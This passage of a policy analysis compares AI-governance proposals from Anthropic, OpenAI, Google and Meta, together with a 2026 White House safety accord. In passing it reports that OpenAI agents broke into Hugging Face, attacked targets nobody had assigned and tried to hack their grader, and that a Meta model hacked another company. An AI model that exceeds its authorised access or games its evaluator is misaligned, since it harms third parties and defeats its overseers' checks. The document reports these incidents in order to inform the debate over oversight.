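Khan worries mainly about the timing of OpenAI's plan. Congress can preempt state laws in a single vote, but CAISI may need years to develop its tests and certify assessors. If preemption comes first, the state duties will end before the federal ones take effect. OpenAI asks for the federal framework to be in place first, but its plan also postpones mandatory evaluation until CAISI is ready, so the framework could become law before its main duty applies. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state rule in force until the matching federal rule takes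 effect.

Mowshowitz fears that Congress might weaken the proposal further, pass it, and never return to the subject. He could accept preemption of specific provisions, such as audits and transparency rules, if the federal replacements were strong and enforced. He thinks preempting every law on frontier risk would give up too much for modest transparency.

### Anthropic's framework becomes a draft bill

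In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had privately given to congressional offices. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The power to block a model is considerably narrower in the draft than in the framework. The framework refers to a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm. The draft requires a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

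A model that would probably help someone build a weapon within two years might pose a significant risk but not an imminent one. The draft would also let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The framework had suggested pooled funding to avoid such a link.

Safety advocates reacted angrily. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Obernolte and Trahan, and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than under existing law. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the bill would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If the final text stated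 this clearly, it would answer much of Hashim's legal objection.

Cimino defends the courts' role as a guard against abuse but agrees that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He also points out that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

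Cimino explained that the figures of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law. But in California they determine which risks a company must assess and describe. In Anthropic's draft they determine when the government may ask a court to stop a model, and a threshold that is reasonable for a written report can be much too high for an emergency power. Cimino said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company would rewrite part of the draft. Cimino was most specific about the change to preemption, under which states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut down its models.

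## Google's proposal for an industry-funded regulator

On 25 June 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic published its federal framework, Google released *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, the fullest current statement of the case for splitting AI rules by risk and use. Under the plan, a new body, the frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), would regulate developers of the most capable models. The industry would fund FARO, and a federal agency would oversee it. Widely deployed applications, such as chatbots and hiring tools, would stay mostly under existing law, with some changes.

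In 2023, Google had asked EU lawmakers to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications. It now accepted special rules for some models based on their capabilities, regardless of how people use them.

### Two kinds of risk

Google argues for two tracks because it sees two different kinds of risk. A model that can break into a power company's network threatens national security, and few officials know how to test for that ability. A hiring tool that gives women lower scores harms particular applicants, and employment law already forbids such discrimination. Google would therefore give the first problem to a specialist body and leave the second to the agencies and courts that now handle such cases.

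The two tracks overlap more than Google acknowledges. Google describes the second track as covering AI "below the frontier", but companies also sell frontier models to the public as chatbots, and a child can become dependent on a powerful chatbot as easily as on a weak one. The plan works only if such a product falls under both tracks. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) identifies a similar problem in a House draft that separates developers from deployers, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are both. Beier and MacCarthy therefore want the law to cover whoever provides a model to the public. Google is a donor to Brookings, which published the paper.

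### "Outputs, not inputs"

For the second track, Google wants laws to address "outputs, not inputs", meaning a system's effects on people rather than how engineers build it. Google's Kent Walker defended the principle in July on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, saying that there may be many ways to reach a safe result, so the law should set the goal and leave the method to developers (Frazier and Walker, 2026). For example, a ban on hiring discrimination applies whether an employer relies on a manager's judgment, a spreadsheet or a language model, and legislators don't have to rewrite it when someone invents a new kind of model.

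Outputs can be hard to judge without information about inputs. A rejected applicant sees only her own result, so to show that the tool scored women lower, she needs other applicants' scores and some record of how the software firm tested the tool. The firm may not keep that record unless a law requires it. Gondwe (2026) argues in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Tech Policy Press) that most existing laws are designed to identify a specific act, an injured person and a responsible institution. AI can spread a harm across several companies, data sources and human decisions, so that no single act clearly breaks the law.

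Google itself departs from the principle when it wants to protect people before they are hurt. For children, it wants federal rules on product design that would ban game-like rewards that encourage unhealthy chatbot use and require disclaimers that a chatbot is not a person.

The principle suits Google's business when applied to copyright, where the main input is training data. Google argues that training on public web pages is fair use, so infringement should depend only on whether a particular output copies a particular work. Website owners could use a machine-readable tag to keep their pages out of training. Gondwe replies that a freelance journalist or a small publisher may never learn that a company has used their work, while a large media group has lawyers and engineers to deal with it.

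### From a safety framework to a confidential report

A company would become a member of FARO by developing a frontier model. Google describes the following duties for members, at least until FARO has technical standards of its own:

1. Publish a safety framework that sets risk thresholds and matching safeguards, and explains how the company secures unreleased models, responds to incidents and oversees its own work.
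2. Give the government early access to any model that advances the state of the art in a sensitive area of national security.
3. Before releasing a materially new model, attest to FARO that the company has followed its framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk.
4. Hire an independent auditor each year to check whether the company kept to its framework.
5. Respond to the auditor's findings, with a plan for corrections, before the auditor finalises the report.

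The final report would go to FARO in confidence.

These are procedural audits, as in Illinois. If a developer promises in its framework to test whether each model can help a novice make a virus, the auditor checks that staff ran the test. In a substantive audit, the auditor would examine the model against an outside standard, perhaps by running a virus test that the developer didn't design. Google wants to begin with procedural audits and says that developers "could be required" to submit to substantive ones once FARO has validated standards, but it sets no date for the change.

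Suppose a developer's staff skip the virus test to meet a launch date, but the company attests that it followed its framework. Nobody outside the company has to check the attestation before the model goes on sale. Months later, the auditor notices the missing test. The company runs it and promises better record-keeping, and the auditor sends the final report to FARO. The public might never find out, whereas in Illinois the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

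Auditors under Google's proposal would also get only "predefined, standardized, and focused" sets of documents, such as model cards, whereas an Illinois auditor can ask for any other material it reasonably needs. A developer that skipped a test is unlikely to say so in its model card, so auditors under Google's proposal could easily miss it.

Google's reasons for these protections are that standard document sets make audits consistent and reduce the risk that trade secrets leak, and that a published report could teach criminals how to get around a model's safeguards. The risk of helping criminals justifies removing technical details from a report, but not hiding whether the company passed. Gondwe proposes public summaries with narrow exceptions for security and trade secrets. Letting a company respond before the report is final is easier to defend, because it corrects auditors' mistakes and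 gets real faults fixed sooner. FARO would still need to see the original finding, because each final report could make a fault look minor even if the company has to repair it every year.

The paper is vague about FARO's powers. Google compares it to bodies that write and enforce binding rules under the supervision and "ultimate veto" of a government agency, and suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department as supervisor. It doesn't explain when that agency could overrule FARO, or what penalty a developer would face for a false attestation. Anthropic's framework would let an agency seek to block a release, but Google mentions no such power. Even the audits may be optional, since *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) calls them "voluntary". *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the plans of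 Google and four other developers under the heading "A variety of proposals without clear rules".

### Hassabis's stricter version

Less than three weeks after the white paper, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published a plan that went further. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes an industry-funded standards body that would test models itself, with help from federal agencies and national laboratories. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would eventually write tests that developers had not seen, so that they couldn't train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if necessary.

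This is much closer to the licensing that Altman requested in 2023 than to an annual check of paperwork, yet it drew support from people who had opposed licences. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, that Altman called it "thoughtful", and that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs research at the safety non-profit LawZero, accepted the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory. His criticism applies more strongly to the white paper, which has neither a timetable nor a firm commitment to compulsory tests.

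Hassabis wanted the body to be working "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering a similar body in July. Officials later circulated a draft executive order. It then stalled, according to the headline of The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

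### A compute threshold as a placeholder

Google thinks a compute threshold is a poor way to identify frontier models. It calls a bare count of FLOP both too broad and too narrow, and Walker's reason is that smaller models keep becoming more capable. Google would still start with the familiar threshold of 10^26 FLOP, until FARO or the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology replaces it with a capability threshold. The new threshold would depend on whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

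The change would affect which of the three invented developers from the comparison of federal plans belong to FARO. Under the placeholder, only the start-up would belong, because it alone trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and Google proposes no financial test. Google's capability threshold would cover the security company, whose small model is the best at breaking into networks, and would cover the other two only if their models also had dangerous abilities.

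However, someone would have to test the security company's model to discover this, and Google doesn't say who would test models from companies that aren't yet members. A developer could therefore avoid FARO by not testing its own model.

### FINRA's record

Google lists several American precedents for FARO, including the body that sets reliability standards for the power grid. Most of the debate has been about the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

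Google's paper links to an article, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), that explains how FINRA works. Brokerage firms must join FINRA to trade securities, and their fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. It writes rules, inspects members, fines them and can ban them permanently. Members can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes often take a few months, which is still much faster than most legislation.

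Thomas reports that the SEC has repeatedly compared this system with alternatives and concluded that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture. The SEC has a stake in that conclusion, since without FINRA it would have to supervise thousands of brokers itself.

Critics say FINRA is too lenient with the firms that fund it. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. He also cites a study by SLCG Economic Consulting, which examined FINRA's power to label high-risk firms "restricted". FINRA gave no firm the label in the first year, while SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises firms that bring or defend securities lawsuits, so its count may be too high, but that would not affect FINRA's count of zero.

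The system has also tended to improve after scandals. In the 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq exchange kept their margins wide by avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, and the SEC responded by requiring more public members on governing boards. Bernie Madoff's fraud prompted FINRA to open an office for whistleblowers. Thomas sees this as a point in the model's favour, because a new regulator can copy the reforms. But an AI regulator that learned mainly from its failures would learn too late, because a catastrophe with a biological weapon can't be undone, whereas investors can recover some of their money after a fraud.

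*Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, traces how the government's role has also grown. In the 1930s, the SEC's chairman wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". Gaps in the exchanges' performance led Congress in 1975 to give the SEC much more control over the private bodies' rules and penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court held in a preliminary ruling that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case.

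That ruling is a problem for a proposal whose main attraction is speed. The Constitution limits how much coercive power Congress can give a private body, so an agency would have to closely supervise a FARO that could keep a model off the market. Each approval and appeal would make the FARO slower and more like the bureaucracy Google wants to avoid. Frazier would have private bodies write tests and run audits, each under an agency that knows the field. Decisions to punish a developer or suspend a model would either stay with the government or take effect only after its prompt review. Private bodies could then still update tests quickly, which is where speed matters most.

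### A dozen firms and no agreed tests

FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so it can discipline almost any of them without endangering its budget. Thomas expects an AI equivalent to have perhaps a dozen. If they shared the cost equally, each would provide about 8 percent of the money, which would give the regulator a financial reason not to antagonise any of them. The members would also be some of the richest and most politically powerful companies in the world. Thomas answers that a small group is easier to watch, and that a frontier developer couldn't hide the way Madoff did among thousands of brokers. A developer can't hide its existence or its public releases, but it can much more easily hide what it does internally.

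Brokers also work under rules that took decades to develop, and an examiner can check a client's statement against the money in the account. Frontier AI has nothing comparable. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that models soon reach the top score on many tests, that evaluators often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and that a model can change after someone has certified it. They recommend certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result. This supports Google's choice to begin with procedural audits.

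Nguyen and colleagues would let developers fund shared testing equipment, but would use only non-industry money to define what "safe" and "tested" mean. They compare developers that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A regulator with no settled standards has to write them, so its members' influence matters more than it would at an established regulator.

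Accounting offers a precedent for that separation. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, writes that the accounting profession set up an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it much like a club. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until it reformed. From 2001, members of the reformed board worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

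### Which harms count as serious

Gondwe mainly criticises the line Google draws between the two tracks. He argues that by treating cyberattacks and weapons as exceptional and most other harms as familiar, Google helps decide which problems lawmakers notice. One of his examples is a local newspaper that loses readers and advertising because search engines and chatbots summarise its reporting, although nobody has clearly copied an article. Google runs the largest search engine, so its own products could cause some of this harm, which its plan would place in the lighter track.

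Any law has to set priorities, and pre-release checks are easier to justify for a weapon that could kill thousands than for a news summary. Gondwe accepts that the plan addresses real weaknesses, and he doesn't hold Google's authorship against it. But his criticism also applies within the frontier track. Google's proposed capability threshold covers cyberattacks and weapons but omits loss of human control, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the EU code all treat as a severe risk. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face would probably count as frontier models because of their hacking ability, but Google's list wouldn't require FARO to test whether they tended to escape their test environments. Hassabis's version adds tests for deception and attempts to bypass safeguards.

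The choice of harms could affect other countries too. Google hopes that foreign governments will automatically accept models FARO has verified. The EU code requires developers to assess loss of control and harmful manipulation, so a European regulator that relied on FARO's verification instead of doing its own assessment could end up checking for fewer harms. Gondwe worries more about countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, which would have had little say in the American standard. Their concerns include failures in local languages and dependence on foreign cloud services.

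### Expertise, pay and industry seats

Google would give FARO's board a mix of independent directors and industry representatives, who would weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". Gondwe argues that a regulator should be able to delay a model when the evidence is incomplete, and objects that this wording makes a company's release schedule part of the national interest. He wants a public-interest majority on the board, funding fixed by law, and limits on staff moving between FARO and the companies. FINRA, the best-known model for FARO, has a majority of directors from outside the industry because the SEC requires it. Google does not promise such a majority, so FARO would be less independent than FINRA on this point.

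Google's case for industry involvement rests on expertise, pay and speed. The people who understand frontier models mostly work for the developers, and Walker argues that a body with industry money could hire computer scientists at market salaries. He adds that models advance every few months, while a statute can stay fixed for years. Turnover at CAISI gives this case some support. Kahn reports that its director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. A body more independent of the White House might keep its experts longer. Its independence would be limited, though, if, as Gadinis argues, a Supreme Court decision in June allows the president to dismiss the head of any supervising agency except the Federal Reserve.

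All three reasons support flexible salaries, secure funding and rules that a regulator can revise quickly, but none requires giving developers seats on the board. FARO could hire their former engineers, borrow current staff for technical committees and consult the companies on every draft, while people with no stake in the next model release voted on the rules. Congress could also set the fees by law, so no developer could threaten to pay less. These terms would preserve most of the benefits Google claims for FARO without giving Google a vote on its own regulation.

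## Calls to slow development and the White House accord of September 2026

The federal plans that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published in June 2026 dealt mainly with the release of new models. Amodei, for instance, wanted governments to be able to keep dangerous systems off the market, according to a summary at the time in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026). In September OpenAI and Anthropic went further and asked for limits on how quickly developers build more capable models, whether or not they release them. On 29 September both companies signed a White House accord on safety with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord does not limit the pace of development, and a company that breaks it faces no penalty.

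### OpenAI on when development should stop

OpenAI moved first, on 9 September, when Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" in a statement that also endorsed four California bills. The rules would cover only the few well-resourced laboratories that build the most capable systems. In June OpenAI had wanted government scientists to advise on releases but leave the decision to developers. Lehane now also wanted governments to set "shared safety bars" for when and how development should slow or stop. He wrote that if a developer could not meet them without slowing down, safety should take priority over new capabilities.

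His main reason is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Agents can do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, so each generation of models helps build the next. Lehane distinguishes this from fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would run the process by themselves. He says such self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until they can do so safely. He also expects dangerous abilities to spread from the largest laboratories to other developers and to open-weight models, which leaves lawmakers limited time to act.

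Lehane concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks, as critics had said for years. He wants democratic standards and independent verification to replace that arrangement. But he doesn't say who would order a developer to stop, or what test result would justify the order. Until Congress acts, OpenAI would itself decide whether to stop, under its safety framework, while working with other laboratories on voluntary standards.

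A rule on development could require steps like those OpenAI says it took with its model Astra. The company began monitoring the full record of the model's work, including its written reasoning, and required an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. A law modelled on these steps would apply before a developer's own engineers could use a new model freely, whereas a law on releases would let them use it for months to build its successor.

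### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

Three days later, Amodei (2026) argued more directly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He shares one of Lehane's reasons but states it more strongly. He thinks AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation, and he says recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry. Amodei uses the term for a process that humans still direct, and Lehane denies only the fully autonomous version, so the two companies disagree less than they appear to.

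His other reason is the break-in at Hugging Face. As Amodei describes it, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system grading them. He attributes the minimal economic damage to the agents' limited abilities. He worries that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

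Amodei gives no calculation for that forecast, which depends on how quickly both attackers' and defenders' tools improve. It is easier to accept his more general point that if an incident did little harm only because the models were weak, it provides no reassurance about stronger models with the same faults. He adds that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it.

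He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, lasting access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
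2. **Coordination in democratic countries.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

The evaluators come first because a promise to slow down is hard to check from outside. Training happens inside a company's data centres, and rivals would see only the models the company releases. The second step is harder. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and an agreement among rivals to hold back their products may break competition law. Amodei says only that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

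When researchers called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could say how they would use the extra time. Models then could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone, so using them to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do cheat, deceive and attack computers, so researchers can now study these behaviors directly. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

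This is a good reason to think that extra time would be more useful now than it was in 2023, but companies might not use it well. A developer could train fewer models and move its staff to sales. The embedded evaluators might notice, but Amodei's plan would also need some agreed measure of how much safety work is enough.

Definitions of "pacing" also differ. Amodei says companies should take adequate time to make models safe while outside evaluators confirm that they have done so, and that this does not mean halting training. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction create AI above a specified level of capability. A developer that made its models safe quickly could move on quickly under Amodei's definition, but might have to wait for the rest of the country to be ready under AI Futures Project's.

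On 14 September, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies had backed the call, and Altman and Musk responded favourably. There is some evidence that OpenAI acted on it. On 28 September the company halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman told CNBC the next day that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

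### Meta's case against review before release

Meta had published an opposing view a month earlier, in Mark Zuckerberg's essay "The Future Is for Everyone" of 10 August. In Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he says he worries more about "centralization" than about any specific risk others discuss. He had introduced the theme in July, in a newspaper article that proposed individual empowerment, invention and a balance of power as principles for AI, according to Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). He proposes giving everyone free or affordable access to very capable AI, and Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* reports that he sees this as a safeguard against concentrated power.

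Zuckerberg also fears losing to foreign developers, and argues that a policy that delays American releases "even by a month" could put the country's lead at risk. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, he rejects review before release and suggests that companies give the government partly trained models and help from their technical staff during training. Officials could then learn early what a model might do and prepare for it, but the release date would not depend on their approval.

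Giving officials access during training has one advantage over a check just before release, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. Meta had reason to know this, since one of its models had hacked another company days before Zuckerberg's essay appeared, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. But officials who found something alarming could only ask Meta to act on it. A partly trained model may also lack dangerous abilities that the finished one has, so early access can't fully replace a final test.

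The competition argument is weaker than it looks. If a review takes a month and the developer trains its next model in the meantime, each release comes a month late, but the delays do not accumulate. Whether a month matters depends on how close foreign rivals are and what they could do in that time.

Wide access also protects people better against some dangers than others. If every company can use a model that finds software flaws, defenders can repair their systems before criminals attack. But if millions of people can use a model that helps make a virus, their access does much less to protect them from the one user who makes it. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* objects that the future Zuckerberg describes is mainly good for Meta. That is a reason to examine his claims closely, but it also applies to the other developers'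 proposals.

### Five developers compared

In November 2026, Pielemeier and colleagues compared the main policy statements of five developers. They consider the dispute over slowing or stopping development the most consequential. The table gives their findings on that dispute and on outside checks.

| Developer | Slowing or stopping | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An agency could block dangerous releases; a global standards body could slow or pause them | Independent evaluators, perhaps assigned at random |
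| OpenAI | CAISI tests models; nothing on whether it could halt a release | Independent audits |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body | Annual audits of whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft | Licences for models and for the data centres that train them | Tests as part of licensing |
| Meta | No review before release; government access during training | None mentioned |

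The comparison makes OpenAI look more cautious about pacing than it was by then, because it relies on the company's policy agenda and Lehane's July article and omits the September statement. Microsoft's entry comes from its 2023 blueprint, which is weak evidence of what the company would support three years later. The blueprint also proposed "safety brakes" that would let operators of critical infrastructure disconnect a misbehaving system.

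The researchers also found that Anthropic and OpenAI both want legal protection for whistleblowers throughout the industry. The companies differ more on foreign policy. Anthropic has suggested a treaty with China, modelled on Cold War arms-limitation agreements, to slow recursive self-improvement, while Meta discusses only cooperation between frontier laboratories and the American government.

### The accord of 29 September

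President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after a meeting in Washington. The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft did not sign. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and that same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it.

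Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the short text, which asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to establish four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
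2. **Internal checks.** A team inside the company confirms that the controls work as intended and that staff fix any faults.
3. **Outside audits.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

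The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The accord covers development because its controls apply during training. It also commits the companies to a result, keeping their models out of other people's systems, whereas most state laws require only that a developer follow its own plan. But the audits are procedural. For example, a developer's only safeguard in a test environment might be a program that records every connection its models make. If a model broke into another firm's network, the developer would have failed in its first commitment, but its internal team and its auditor could both truthfully report that the program worked as intended. The directors would hear about the break-in, but nothing in the four layers requires the company to stop training, tell the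 victim or publish the audit.

The internal checks and the board committee could still help with the common problem of managers overruling their safety staff. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models hacked outside systems. Under the accord, staff should be able to take such warnings to independent directors, though this would help only if the directors were willing to delay a product.

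Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". He defended self-policing partly by saying that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily, although the accord relies on outside auditors to examine how companies control them. He said federal law enforcement would deal with misuse. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) adds that Trump planned to name an overseer and suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over the industry. It also reports that the companies were already taking, or had promised to take, some of the steps.

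Amodei and Zuckerberg called the accord a start, while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The text leaves open the possibility of legislation, stating that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

Amodei later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. The resemblance is loose, because Anthropic has begun to give evaluators access like an employee's, while a company could satisfy the accord by hiring a firm to inspect its controls once a year. The accord also has no equivalent of his proposed limits on the rate of progress, which he considered necessary for safety work to keep up.

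The White House has since made the commitment on audits more specific. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by 4 December the White House's "SI Force" had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The accord sets no penalty for missing the deadline, but the government can put pressure on developers in other ways, as its June export controls on Anthropic's models showed.

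### Objections to self-policing

Civil-society groups had rejected voluntary commitments before the companies signed. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by ARI (2026), organisations including Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute called for binding government safety standards for advanced AI. They wanted mandatory independent evaluations of the models and their development, because voluntary transparency would reveal only what companies chose to disclose. They also asked Congress to treat federal rules as a minimum and let states go further.

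The accord meets very little of this. It calls for independent audits, but each company chooses its own auditor and does not have to share the results with outsiders. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing, because the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve. His colleague Shri Narayanan was more favourable, and saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in making models safer.

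Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants regulation and strong legal liability, so that developers bear the cost of the risks they take. Courts may settle some questions of liability without a new statute. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, brought under a California computer-fraud law. The plaintiffs argue that the models' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic told prospective investors that it was unclear which laws would apply to harm from its chatbots and that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". That uncertainty may make companies more careful, but it also means victims can't know in advance whether anyone will have to pay.

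Other critics accept that development should slow but object to the people proposing it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, had made a profit for two quarters in a row, and put its potential market at $30 trillion. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

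Smaller developers have their own reasons to distrust the proposals. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, published a post on who gets to define the rules for AI, and Pielemeier and colleagues list the company among the competitors that pushed back against the calls for regulation. Cohere did not sign the accord, but it could have to follow the resulting standards if Congress made them law.

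### Avoiding rules and shutting out rivals

Some critics accuse the largest developers of avoiding binding rules, while others accuse them of seeking rules that would keep competitors out. The accusations partly concern different companies, so they are less contradictory than they sound. Meta opposes review before release, whereas Anthropic has asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

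Both could also be true of a single company, since compliance costs weigh most on small developers. If Congress made the accord's four layers compulsory for everyone who trains an advanced model, for example, the signatories would change little, since they already do much of this. But a firm with forty employees and a board of four would have to find independent directors, set up an internal control team and pay an outside auditor. The law would then constrain new competitors more than the companies that helped to write it.

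A limit on the pace of development could favour the leader too, depending on its design. Suppose that one company is six months ahead of another at the current rate of progress:

- If a law halves everyone's rate, the second company will need twelve months to reach the leader's present level. Measured in time, the lead has doubled.
- If a law instead forbids models above the leader's present level until they are safer, the second company will catch up in six months, and the lead will disappear.

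Amodei does not choose between these designs, but he writes that coordinated pacing would let frontier developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Read charitably, this means that no company should lose business for being careful, which is necessary if companies are to cooperate. Critics can fairly answer that preserving every company's commercial position helps the leading company most.

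He has another reason to want Anthropic in front. In his second essay, he argues that a leading company can improve the industry's practices, because competitors will copy its safety work if that work attracts recruits and customers. He admits that leading also speeds up the whole field, and says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. If he is right, keeping Anthropic ahead would serve both safety and shareholders, which makes it difficult for outsiders to tell the two motives apart.

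There is better evidence so far for the charge of avoiding rules, although it doesn't apply equally to everyone. The accord is not binding. Anthropic called for limits on development in September, but the draft bill it had circulated in Congress by October would let the government seek to stop a model only when a catastrophe was imminent. Hashim warned that passing such a weak bill could use up the political opportunity for a stronger one. But OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly asked Congress for mandatory rules, which Trump opposes. The White House is at least partly responsible for the accord's lack of penalties.

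The charge of shutting out rivals is still mostly a prediction, since a voluntary accord keeps no one out of the market. OpenAI proposed to exempt start-ups and small developers, and warned against "entrenching incumbents". That exemption would address much of Cohere's likely concern about cost while a company is small. It would be less helpful to a company approaching the frontier, which would become subject to the full set of duties just as it began to compete with the companies that proposed them.

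### The bills before Congress

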